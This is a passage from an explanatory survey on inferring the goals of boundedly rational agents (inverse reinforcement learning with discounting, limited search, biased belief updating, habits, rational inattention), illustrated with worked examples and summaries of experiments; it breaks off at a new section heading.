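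Agents can also be short-sighted about information. Suppose a diner has ten evenings to eat out. Her usual restaurant is worth 6 an evening, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 an evening. The new restaurant is worth 5 an evening on average, so a diner who ignores what she might learn never tries it and collects 60 in total. A far-sighted diner tries it on the first evening. If it is good, she stays with it and collects 100, and if it is bad, she returns to her usual restaurant and collects 54, for an average of 77.

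Suppose an observer knows these odds and the value of the usual restaurant, but not how much the diner would enjoy a good new one. If the observer assumes that she is far-sighted, he will infer from her refusal to try the new restaurant that this value is below 6.6, because at any higher value trying it would be worthwhile, but the true value is 10. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to consider that she may be ignoring what she could learn. Choices between restaurants she already knows would be better evidence of her tastes, because she has nothing left to learn from them.

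### What inconsistent discounting hides

Even with unlimited data, an observer may be unable to work out what would be best for an inconsistent agent. Under the standard models of the agent, ambiguity in the inferred reward function does not prevent the observer from identifying the optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same. But Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, its behaviour does not, in general, contain enough information about the reward function to identify the optimal policy. This limits every IRL algorithm that relies on that behaviour alone. The result also covers short horizons, which Skalse and Abate treat as a discount function that equals 1 up to some step and 0 afterwards.

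Part of the problem is that "optimal" has no single meaning for such an agent. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at first, so the agent joins. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. An optimal agent could reasonably be one that sticks to its first plan, does what seems best at each moment, or plans around what it will later do. Skalse and Abate therefore define three versions of the Boltzmann-rational agent and analyse what an observer can learn about each.

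At the junction, the same choices can fit different rewards. Suppose the walker discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, the bakery is worth 8, and turning right brings a reward of x on entering the street and y at the library one step later. The walker then values the right turn at x + y/2. If we infer from the choices that this value is 7, the walker may love the street and not care about the library (x = 7, y = 0), or the reverse (x = 0, y = 14).

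An observer who wants to advise the walker needs a consistent standard, such as a discount factor of 0.9 per step. By this standard, turning right is worth 7 to the street lover, who should go to the bakery instead, and 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 to the library lover, who should turn right. If the walker discounted exponentially, the observer could adopt the walker's own discount factor and would recommend the same turn under every reward function that fitted the choices.

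More varied observations would help in this example. Suppose the walker had to commit to a destination two steps before the junction. From there the bakery is worth 8/3, or about 2.7. Turning right is worth 7/3, or about 2.3, to the street lover and 14/4, or 3.5, to the library lover, so the two would tend to commit to different destinations. Evans and colleagues avoid the problem by attaching utilities to restaurants, so their program's hypotheses exclude an agent that just enjoys a particular street. Some of their human subjects thought of this possibility, and a fondness for long walks was among the explanations that people rated in the first experiment.

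### Search that stops early

The hyperbolic and short-horizon agents in these models still work out the consequences of every route within their reach. This is unrealistic for harder problems, which have too many routes to check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model an agent that searches for a while, acts on the best partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out.

One of their test problems is a maze in which the agent wants one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door, so an agent that uses a key too early can permanently lose access to its gem. The model with a fixed horizon works poorly here because the only reward comes from reaching the gem. Until the gem is within the horizon, the agent has no reason to prefer one route over another.

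In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the agent draws a random *search budget*, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops. The distribution makes very short and very long searches unlikely, and with the settings used in the main tests the average is 38 states. The agent examines promising states first, but not reliably:

P(examine s next) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s))/γ),

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s) is a rough estimate of the distance from s to the goal, and γ sets how erratic the search is. The search ends at the goal or when the budget runs out, and the agent sets off for the last state it examined. If it meets something that the plan didn't anticipate, it draws a new budget and searches again.

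The rough estimate of distance can lead an agent to lock itself out. If the estimate ignores doors, a gem just behind two locked doors looks close, so a short search will favour opening the first door with the only key over making a long trip to collect more keys. The agent then follows this mistaken plan for many steps, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent makes each mistake independently of the last.

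To infer the goal exactly, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of every plan the agent might have formed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate this sum with a *particle filter*. Each particle combines a guess about the agent's goal with a plan the agent might be following. The main accuracy tests used ten particles per goal. After each move, the program extends the plans that have run out and reweights each particle by how well it predicted the move. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the program drops the poor guesses and copies the good ones. For agents that double back or fail completely, it also tries new goals and revises plans from the point where they stopped matching the agent's route.

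This saves a lot of computation, because the program never has to find the best action in every state for every goal. The table compares the program with two Boltzmann-rational models on four problems. One model calculated the action values from randomly sampled states. The other received the agents' routes in advance, which would be impossible in real use, and concentrated on the states along them. The percentages show how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three quarters of a route, with the average computing time per step in brackets.

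| Problem | Interrupted search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, given the routes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: deliver a passenger, 3 goals | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Maze with keys, 3 goals | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Spell a word with blocks, 5 goals | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Attack computer servers, 20 goals | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

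The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than chance in the maze and the server problem, but its calculation of the action values never converged on these problems, so the result is little evidence against its account of the agent. Given the routes in advance, it ranked the true goal first more often than the search model did on all four problems, even though the suboptimal routes in the data came from the search model, which should have favoured that model. Interrupted search has the clear advantage of making hard problems manageable. In the maze, the search model visited about 2,100 states and the ordinary Boltzmann model 250,000. The running times are only a rough guide because the two programs ran on different computers and in different languages.

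Interrupted search also gave the true goal a higher probability early on. Halfway through a route in the word problem, the average was 83%, compared with 29% for the Boltzmann model that had the routes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to where each model places the randomness. If an agent follows a plan, a few purposeful moves reveal much of the plan, whereas an agent that chooses each move noisily might have made them by accident. Some of the difference may also come from setting β to 1, which makes the Boltzmann model's inferences more cautious.

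The models differ most when an agent fails. In one example, an agent that wants the blue gem wastes its only key and can no longer reach any gem. The Boltzmann model assumes that the agent knows its true prospects, which are now equally bad in every direction. Further moves therefore give no information about the agent's goal, and the model's best guess remains the red gem. The search model identifies the blue gem as soon as the agent turns towards the first door. In a pilot study with eight people and ten routes, the search model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

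Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also had five people solve the problems themselves, 30 times each. The program ranked their true goals first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the word problem, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. The sample is very small, but this test is more relevant than agreement with onlookers because the program's inferences could be checked against the people's known goals.

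In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added two kinds of mistakes besides bad plans to the same model. At each step, the agent has a small probability of swapping its goal for a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", or of returning to the original. It may also carry out a different action from the one it intended, such as dropping a block. The observer can often tell these mistakes apart by how long they last. Someone who steps out of the house and immediately turns back for their keys may have made a slip, but someone who turns back at the bus stop more likely forgot to plan for the keys.

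Alanqary and colleagues showed people 16 routes through the maze, some with mistakes, and asked which gem the agent wanted. The inferences of a model that allowed for both planning mistakes and slips correlated at 0.87 with the average answers of 18 people. Models that didn't allow for planning mistakes did slightly better on routes that contained only slips, but much worse on routes with planning mistakes. In the word problem, people recognised "pear" as the goal as soon as the agent had stacked all four letters, although two were in the wrong order. The researchers chose the model's settings to match the human answers, though its advantage in the maze held up under most other settings. Because they also designed the routes, the correlations show how people interpret mistakes, but not how often inferences about real people's goals would be right.

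### Treating the amount of planning as unknown

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix the distribution of search budgets in advance. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both that distribution and the goal from behaviour. They describe an agent that goes to an orange star when routes to it and to a blue star are both easy to find, but goes to the blue star when finding a route to the orange one takes a longer search. The best routes are equally long in both cases. A Boltzmann-rational agent would therefore choose the same way in both, because its choices depend on what the stars are worth and not on how hard a route is to find. A limited search explains the switch, and a helper who understood this could point the agent in the right direction at the start.

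Jacob and colleagues assume that the agent plans with an *anytime algorithm*, which improves its answer step by step and can return a usable answer whenever it stops. The budget b is then a whole number, the number of steps the agent takes before it acts. The observer doesn't see b, so the model averages over it:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | i) × π(a | s, R, b), with the sum running over all budgets b.

Here P(b | i) is the distribution of budgets for agent or group i, and π(a | s, R, b) is the probability that an agent with reward function R and budget b chooses action a. With an anytime algorithm, a single run with a budget of 20 provides all twenty terms of the average, because the run also produces the answer for every smaller budget. The observer then adjusts the rewards and the budget distributions together to make the observed actions as probable as possible, allowing for any prior.

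Inference can separate an agent's rewards from its planning budget only if the data vary in the right way, such as in how hard each goal is to find. If the blue star were always easy to find and the orange one always hard, an agent that kept going to the blue star might prefer it or might be a poor planner. If the agent goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, it doesn't prefer the blue one, assuming its preferences stay the same.

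The first test used five simulated agents in mazes where each of the five exits had its own reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead, and the program had to infer both the rewards and how far each agent looked ahead. It recovered the number of moves almost perfectly. In new positions it predicted the exact next move 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always looked 20 moves ahead. The Boltzmann model's inferred β values did not differ significantly between the five agents.

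The maze is the most favorable test of the method, because the agents planned in the way the program assumed. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors come entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. Some must also come from the agents' random choices, but if the suggestion is even partly right, the program inferred how far ahead the agents planned more accurately than it inferred their rewards. The paper reports no direct measure of how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones.

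The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour and another has to pick it out of three. The speaker may simply name the colour, or may consider how the listener will interpret the word, for example by calling a purple patch "blue" because another patch is more obviously purple. The budget is the number of times the speaker and listener reason about each other in this way, and the goal to infer is the colour the speaker had in mind.

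In this game, modelling the budget made almost no difference to how often the program found the right colour. With separate budgets for players of different skill, it was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model. With separate budgets for rounds of different difficulty, it was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the Boltzmann model. A listener that took every word literally was right 83.3% of the time. The inferred budgets were more informative. They indicated that the weakest players always spoke literally, while stronger players sometimes considered the listener.

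Jacob and colleagues modelled chess players as searching a tree of possible moves, and measured the planning budget by the number of positions examined. The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. Their model correctly predicted 44.2% of moves. A rival method that adjusted how much the search relies on the moves people usually make predicted 43.8%, and a model without search predicted 42.1%. The rival was not a Boltzmann model, so the result doesn't show whether budget models predict better than Boltzmann models. It doesn't test goal inference either, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player was trying to win. For the same reason, a researcher could fit a budget to a language model's chess moves without learning anything about its goals.

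### What the observer must know beforehand

All of these methods need an accurate description of the environment, and most also need a short list of possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program chose among 3 to 20 goals, which they call a limitation because people can have endlessly many. They also assume that each goal is final, so if someone collects a key to open a door on the way to a gem, the program must treat the gem as their goal from the start.

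More recent work in robotics removes the need to list possible goals by hand. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a robot is shown one to three demonstrations of a household task, and a model trained on images and text proposes goals the person might have had. Each proposal is a short program, such as one that puts the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A planner scores how rational the demonstrations would have been if the person had had that goal, and the model uses the scores to improve its proposals. In new scenes, this raised the success rate by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with methods that used such a model and a planner but did not score proposals in this way. The robot can still only find goals that the model proposes and that the planner can express as picking up, moving and placing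 objects.

The observer also has to know roughly how the agent plans. Jacob and colleagues inferred how long their simulated agents searched, but gave the program the agents' search method and the formula they used to judge their position. A wrong assumption about planning can make the inferences much less accurate. In the word problem, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program was 87% accurate when it assumed the right way of estimating distance, but 43% accurate when the agents used a cruder one. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the agents' more random behaviour, which would be hard for any observer to interpret. In the maze, where the agents used a better estimate than the program assumed, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%.

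Every model assumes that the agent searches for what it wants, which rules out the sign reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The models also assume that the agent handles evidence correctly. Evans and colleagues let Beth start out wrong about whether the noodle shop is open, but she revises her belief by Bayes' rule once she sees the closed door.

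## Agents with wrong beliefs or faulty updating

People often give new evidence too much or too little weight, and an observer who overlooks this will misjudge what they want. Suppose Ruth lives beside a river that floods in one week out of ten. This week there is a flood warning, and warnings are four times as likely before a flood as before a dry week. She will pay at most £100 to hire a barrier that would keep the water out. The observer wants to know how much harm she thinks a flood would do.

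The odds of a flood before the warning are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies them by 4, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of about 0.31. If Ruth believes this, she must put the harm at £325, because 0.31 × 325 is about 100. If she instead gives too little weight to how rare floods are, and in effect uses the square root of the prior odds, she starts from 1 to 3, arrives at 4 to 3, and believes that the probability of a flood is about 0.57. She must then put the harm at only £175. Her payment is therefore consistent with a ratio of harm to cost of 3.25 if she follows Bayes' rule, and of 1.75 if she underweights the prior odds in this way.

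The same confound arises in any choice under uncertainty, because the agent multiplies each utility by a probability. If we double the probability of one situation, halve every utility in it and rescale the probabilities to sum to one, the agent still ranks its actions the same way. We can therefore infer only the product of probability and utility from choices made with a single set of beliefs.

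### Weighting the prior and the evidence

The economist David Grether and others have studied faulty updating with a formula that attaches an exponent to each part of Bayes' rule:

believed odds = (prior odds)^b × (likelihood ratio)^c.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the event is coming divided by its probability if the event isn't coming. For Ruth's warning, it is 4. Bayes' rule is the case b = c = 1. When b is below 1, the agent gives too little weight to how common the event is, and when c is below 1, it learns too little from the evidence. The table shows what an observer should conclude from Ruth's £100 under different exponents.

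| Weight on prior odds (b) | Weight on evidence (c) | Believed probability of a flood | Inferred harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | £325 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.57 | £175 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | £125 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 | £550 |

All of these rows are plausible. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read a description of a person and judged whether that person was an engineer or a lawyer. They gave nearly the same answers whether they were told that 70% or 30% of the group were engineers, which corresponds to a b close to zero. Most experiments that varied the prior found that people gave it too little weight, though a few found the opposite. People also tend to learn too little from evidence. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 12 cards were drawn from one of two decks, and 8 of them favoured the first deck. The correct probability that the cards came from that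 deck was 94%, but the median answer was 70%, which gives a c of about 0.3.

A person's exponents b and c seem to depend on the problem, so measuring them once may not be enough. When Kahneman and Tversky raised the sample to 60 cards in the same proportions, the median answer was still 70%, although the correct probability was above 99.99%. The exponent that fits this answer is only 0.06. This result is extreme, since other experiments found that people take some account of sample size. The exponent can also exceed 1. Griffin and Tversky (1992) found that people learned too little when the evidence distinguished sharply between two hypotheses and too much when it hardly distinguished between them. In one pair of conditions, the median answers were 90% where Bayes' rule gives 99.9%, and 85% where it gives 80%. The corresponding values of c are about 0.3 and 1.3. An observer who measured Ruth's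 exponents on weather warnings could easily misinterpret her choices about health insurance by using the same values.

### Data that separate belief from desire

One remedy is to see how much Ruth will pay when the evidence changes but the harm stays the same. In a week with no information, the likelihood ratio is 1. If she follows Bayes' rule and puts the harm at £325, she will pay up to £32.50 for the barrier. If she uses the square root of the prior odds and puts the harm at £175, she believes the probability is 0.25 and will pay up to £43.75. A second week can therefore distinguish these two explanations, although other combinations of harm and exponents could fit both payments.

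If the prior stays the same throughout, the observer has three unknowns: the harm, the distorted prior odds and the exponent on the evidence. Three warnings of different known strengths are generally enough to determine them, provided that Ruth weights all the warnings in the same way. The method works poorly if she still thinks a flood is improbable after every warning. Her payment is then almost exactly the harm times the believed odds, so doubling the harm and halving the odds leaves it almost unchanged.

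The observer may find it easier to take belief out of the choice. If Ruth knew that a flood was coming, the most she would pay for the barrier would be what avoiding the harm is worth to her. Alternatively, the observer could take the harm out of the choice by offering her a ticket that pays £100 if the river floods. If she will pay up to £57 for it, she presumably believes the probability of a flood is 0.57. But this works only if money is worth the same to her whether or not the river floods. If she would need money more after a flood, the amount she will pay for the ticket again depends on both belief and desire.

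When the observer can't arrange such choices, they can infer goals and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out a model of this kind, in which the observer considers every combination of a goal and a history of beliefs. If the observer can see the true state of the world, the calculation amounts to

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(beliefs | states) × P(actions | beliefs, goal).

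The middle term describes how the agent forms its beliefs, so a model of faulty updating would go there. The paper assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, which removes the term and leaves the observer to infer only the goal and any states hidden from the observer. Without that assumption, the observer needs another source for the middle term.

### Wrong ideas about how the world works

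Ruth's beliefs concern an event she can't influence. People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. A beginner driving on an icy road may steer into a ditch because they expect the car to respond as it does on dry asphalt. An observer who assumes the driver knows how cars handle on ice would conclude that they wanted to end up in the ditch.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such misunderstandings before they infer goals. Their model of the agent is the maximum causal entropy model, with one change to the action values:

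Q(s,a) = the average of R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) over the next states s′ that the agent expects.

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state and γ is the discount factor. Standard IRL averages over the next states that the action actually produces. Reddy and colleagues instead average over the next states that the agent expects, which are given by an unknown *internal model*. The agent plans nearly optimally under this model, and its mistakes come from the differences between the model and the real world.

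The program first learns from tasks with known rewards, as in one version of Shah and colleagues' method. It searches for the internal model that makes the agent's actions in these tasks most probable, then keeps that model fixed and infers the rewards in new tasks.

A single known task isn't enough to identify the agent's internal model, because the observer can explain any action by supposing that the agent expects it to lead straight to the target. With several targets in different places, the same model has to explain journeys to all of them, which rules out most of these explanations. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the expectations that the observer could attribute to the agent to outcomes that some available action could produce. This helped when the agent's mistakes followed the same pattern everywhere, but had mixed results when they varied from place to place.

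Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in a 7 × 7 grid. One agent had its buttons mixed up, so pressing "left" might move it down. Standard IRL assumed that the agent knew what the buttons did and inferred the wrong rewards. Once the new method had learned what the agent thought each button did, it could infer rewards accurately from the same kind of clumsy behaviour. A rival method that tried to learn the rewards and the internal model together did better than chance but much worse than this. Reddy and colleagues connect its difficulty to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. They say their own method could in principle work without known rewards, but in practice this usually made the right internal model too hard to find.

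The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they were underestimating gravity. The program compared 100 random versions of the game's physics and found that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower game. To help, whenever a player pressed a button, the program calculated where the player would expect to go in the slower game, then took the action that came closest to producing that result in the real one. With this help, players landed successfully much more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

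This is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it, because a player with accurate beliefs and slow reflexes would also do better in a slower game. Assisted players switched between actions 84 times a minute instead of 18, which suggests that speed was a large part of their difficulty. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too hard to calculate with. Explaining the physics would help someone with false beliefs, but not someone who understands it and can't use it quickly enough. The experiment also didn't test whether the method could infer unknown goals, since everyone was trying to land between the flags.

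### Goals and internal models together

Neuroscientists usually can't use known rewards to work out an animal's beliefs first, because the rewards are part of what they want to learn. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) therefore infer beliefs and rewards together in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They call their agents "rational but not optimal" because each agent updates its beliefs and chooses its actions correctly according to its own model of the world, but that model may be wrong.

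One example is a task in which a "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground of a virtual landscape. An animal must steer to where the firefly was and stop there to get a reward. It can estimate its speed from the movement of the ground, but no landmarks show its position. An animal that overestimates its speed will stop short of the target. An observer who assumed that the animal judged its speed correctly might conclude that it dislikes long journeys.

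Kwon and colleagues describe each possible agent by a list of numbers, θ, which covers its rewards, its beliefs about how the world changes and how reliable it thinks its senses are. They first train a neural network to act well for any θ, so they don't have to solve the task again for each one. The observer has a recording of an animal's movements but not of what it perceived. The program starts with a guess at θ and generates 50 sequences of perceptions and beliefs that the animal might have had. It then adjusts θ to make those perceptions and the recorded actions more probable, and repeats both steps until θ settles.

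With 500 simulated fireflies, the estimates of both rewards and beliefs closely matched the true values. In Reddy and colleagues' experience, learning both at once rarely works, but Kwon and colleagues' program only had to find a short list of numbers within a model whose form it already knew. Their simulated agents also came from the same family of models that the program searched. The result therefore shows that the method can find the right member of a family, but gives little indication of what it would infer about an animal outside that family.

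Assuming that the agent updates correctly is less restrictive than it seems, because a wrong internal model can have the same effect as faulty updating. Suppose Ruth knows that warnings are four times as likely before floods but learns too little from them, with c = 1/2. After a warning, she doubles her odds of a flood. She would do the same if she used Bayes' rule but thought that warnings were only twice as likely before floods. An observer who only wants to know how much harm she expects could use either account. An observer who wants to help her would need to know whether she lacks accurate information about the warnings or practice in using it.

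*Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* tests a method on people before applying it to monkeys. Subjects could perform the task with either of two objectives in mind. The researchers used simulations to find features of behaviour that distinguished the objectives, and checked that these features revealed which objective people had been told to pursue. They then applied the same test to monkeys, which behaved similarly to people under matched conditions. However, a monkey might produce the same pattern for a reason that applied to neither the people nor the simulations.

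### When thinking has a cost

Reddy's and Kwon's methods attribute an agent's mistakes to wrong beliefs about the world. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) adds limits on how much information the agent can process. Its agent maximises reward minus three penalties: one for choosing differently from a default policy, one for using a model of the world that differs from a neutral reading of the evidence, and one for changing its beliefs in surprising ways. Each penalty is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they are the same.

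Three parameters control these costs. *Flexibility* sets how readily the agent leaves its default policy for a better action, and plays the same role as β for a Boltzmann-rational agent. *Adaptivity* sets how willing the agent is to let surprising evidence change its beliefs. *Optimism* determines how much the agent favours models of the world in which its actions turn out well. If the optimism parameter is ω, the agent gives each model m a probability proportional to

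P(m) × exp(ω × the value of the action if m is true),

where P(m) is the neutral probability. Suppose two accounts of a medical test are equally likely, and the test would be worth 1 unit more if the first were true. With ω = 0, the agent gives that account a probability of 50%, but with ω = 1 it gives it 73%.

Optimism makes belief and desire harder to separate, because an optimistic agent's beliefs depend on its rewards. An observer could otherwise separate them by holding Ruth's beliefs fixed and varying the harm, or by offering her a bet on the flood to find out what she believes. But if Ruth is optimistic, the stakes of the bet could change the belief it is meant to measure.

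Jarrett and colleagues show what an observer can miss without these parameters. In a simulated clinic, half of the patients have a disease, and a test gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each test subtracts 1 point from the doctor's reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 36. The probability of disease is 84% after two positive tests and 93% after three. An unbiased doctor waits for the third test before diagnosing the disease. An optimistic doctor stops after two because she reads too much into the results. A doctor with low adaptivity reads the results correctly but also stops after two, because she requires less evidence for a diagnosis.

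The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times the reward for a correct one. When Jarrett and colleagues applied ordinary Bayesian IRL to the two biased doctors, it inferred ratios of about 2.7 for the optimistic doctor and 2.6 for the one with low adaptivity, a difference well within the margin of error. These estimates make both doctors appear to care less about mistakes than they actually do. The researchers' own method could distinguish the two doctors.

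The method could do this because the researchers gave it the true rewards. Jarrett and colleagues accept that an observer has to fix something in advance to avoid the impossibility result, so they fix the rewards and infer the biases. This makes sense for a hospital that knows what it wants from its doctors and wants to find where they fall short. But it doesn't solve the problem of inferring an agent's goals, and the paper doesn't show how well the method would do if the rewards and all three parameters were unknown.

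The same issue affects the paper's application to real doctors. Jarrett and colleagues used six-monthly records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease to model the decision whether to order a brain scan. They assumed a reward of −1 for each scan and 2.5 for becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition. The doctors' optimism was 0.26 over all patients, on the scale where zero is neutral. It was about 0.002 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 0.001 for women and 0.0004 for patients over 75. Jarrett and colleagues point out that doctors recognise all three as risk factors, so more caution would make sense.

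The contrast with the overall figure is large, but the three groups' values are all so close to neutral that the differences between them probably mean little. The fit also assumes that certainty is worth the same for every patient. If doctors think it matters more for high-risk patients, this difference in values will appear in the fit as a difference in optimism. Jarrett and colleagues call the parameters an "as-if" interpretation and don't claim that they describe how doctors actually think. The parameters can still be useful for comparing doctors, as long as everyone accepts the assumed rewards.

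### Habits that look like preferences

The default policy in Jarrett and colleagues' model can represent a habit. If P₀(a) is the probability of action a by default, the agent chooses with probability

P(a) ∝ P₀(a) × exp(βQ(a)).

Suppose Tom prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit, and β = 1. He has worked for years in an office where nearly everyone drinks coffee, so by default he takes coffee 80% of the time. His preference for tea raises the odds that he chooses it from 20/80 to (20/80) × e, or about 0.68, so he chooses tea about 40% of the time. An observer who fits a plain Boltzmann model to his choices will wrongly conclude that he prefers coffee by 0.39 units.

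To see how the observer could correct the error, we can take logarithms:

ln(odds of tea) = β × (value of tea − value of coffee) + ln(default odds of tea).

Multiplying the difference in value would help separate Tom's habit from his tastes, because the habit only adds a constant to that difference. If he had to choose one drink for three days instead of for a single day, tea would be better by 3 units, but the habit would stay the same. The odds of tea would be e³/4, or about 5, and he would choose it 83% of the time. Offering him a small payment to choose tea wouldn't help, because the payment adds another constant. The observer could also watch him in a country where he has no habit to follow, as long as his tastes stay the same there.

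A habit can look like a belief as well as a preference. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* reports that mice choose almost as well as their prior expectations allow, and that these expectations depend on the animals' previous actions, not on what they previously saw. The expectations predict choices best on trials with no visible stimulus, when the mice have no other evidence. A mouse that chose left several times may now expect the reward on the left, or may just be inclined to repeat itself. The researchers acknowledge that the signal for these expectations might be called "motor preparation" in motor areas of the brain, but they consider the name less important than the signal's properties. The difference between a belief and a habit matters more for inferring goals because, in the models discussed here, a larger reward increases the effect of a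 belief about where the reward is but leaves the effect of a habit unchanged.

In a sequence of decisions, the penalty for departing from a default policy can also change which destination an agent chooses. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a ship's captain who can sail to three ports, worth 10, 5 and 1. Some of the water is full of sharks, and entering it carries a penalty of 100. The ship always goes where the captain steers it. A captain with unlimited attention would take the direct route to the best port, but this captain is tired and likely to make mistakes, and so heads for the second-best port by a route that leaves more room for error.

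Standard IRL would reject the true reward function even if the observer knew the captain's policy exactly, because sailing straight to the best port is better under the true rewards. Çelikok and colleagues show more generally that, for some agents of this kind, no fixed reward for each state and action would make their behaviour optimal in the ordinary sense, because the penalty for departing from the default depends on the agent's overall pattern of behaviour.

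They solve this by treating the agent as one member of a large population in which everyone's reward depends on how the population behaves. A reward function counts as a candidate if the observed behaviour is the best response to a population that behaves the same way. This keeps the true reward function among the candidates, but the observer still has to choose a family of reward functions to search. The maximum causal entropy model already allows for a captain who expects to make random slips. But it corresponds to a default policy that favours every action equally, so it can't represent a captain who drifts towards a familiar route.

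### Choosing what to notice

Agents can also limit their own information on purpose. *Rational inattention*, an idea developed by the economist Christopher Sims, assumes that taking in information requires effort, so the agent chooses how much to take in. Ruth might read every river forecast carefully, glance at the headlines or ignore the news, depending on how much is at stake and how tedious she finds forecasts. The observer sees when she puts up the barrier, but not what she read beforehand.

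*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) defines a rationally inattentive agent by two conditions. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has noticed, and it chooses what to notice so as to maximize expected utility minus the cost of attention. The paper credits Caplin and Dean (2015) and Caplin and Martin (2015) with a general test of whether any utility function and cost of attention could explain a set of choices as those of such an agent.

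The condition on actions can bound the agent's utilities even though its information is hidden. Suppose an observer doesn't know which forecasts Ruth read, but knows that she puts up the barrier in 60% of the weeks when the river floods and 20% of the weeks when it doesn't. Since floods come in one week out of ten, a flood follows 25% of the time when the barrier is up and about 5% of the time when it isn't. If she makes good use of what she notices, the barrier must be worth its cost at 25% and not worth it at 5%. At a cost of £100, the harm of a flood must therefore be between £400 and £1,900.

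The condition on attention applies when the observer sees the agent in more than one situation. Call Ruth's ways of paying attention A₁ when little is at stake and A₂ when a lot is. Let G₁ and G₂ be the expected utility that each way of paying attention would bring her in those two situations, before subtracting its cost. If she chooses her attention well, and the cost of each way of paying attention is the same in both situations, then

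G₁(A₁) + G₂(A₂) ≥ G₁(A₂) + G₂(A₁).

If this were false, she could swap the two ways of paying attention and gain utility at no extra attention cost. So if Ruth judged floods more accurately when her furniture was upstairs than when it was on the ground floor, the observer could reject rational inattention with a fixed cost of attention, however tedious she finds forecasts.

The test has the considerable advantage of not assuming a particular cost of attention, but it assumes that the agent knows how common each situation is and updates by Bayes' rule. If Ruth instead updates from the square root of the prior odds, the same choices imply a harm between £200 and £700. Passing the test also doesn't identify the agent's goals. Indifference between all outcomes passes trivially, like the zero reward in standard IRL, and a wide range of utility functions may remain even when the observer excludes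 it.

Hoiles and colleagues applied a version of the test to YouTube. They grouped videos either by category or by their look and description, and treated each group's viewers, about 3,500 people, as a single agent. The hidden situation was a video's popularity, measured by its views, and the action was how much the viewers commented and whether they liked or disliked the video. Most groups behaved consistently with rational inattention, and the inferred utilities indicated that users preferred to comment on videos they perceived as popular.

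It is hard to know how much of this reflects preferences. Popular videos have more viewers who could comment, so they would attract more comments even if nobody cared about popularity. A group of thousands can also look like one consistent agent even when its members want different things. The inferred utilities helped predict how groups would respond to other videos, but a model could do that without describing what any particular viewer wanted.

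## Agents that forget

A rationally inattentive agent chooses what to notice, but an agent can also notice something, understand it correctly and then forget it. Suppose Ruth reads on Monday that the river will probably flood on Friday. By Thursday she has forgotten, so she doesn't hire the barrier. She has no false ideas about floods or warnings, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly, but only to the evidence she still remembers.

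The agents that Kwon and colleagues studied may be wrong about how the world works, but they remember everything they perceive, so each observation adds to the evidence they already had. When an agent forgets, evidence it has already used can disappear or change, and its beliefs can shift even when nothing happens. The remedy also differs, because Ruth needs a reminder rather than a better explanation of river forecasts.

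### Making the most of a small memory

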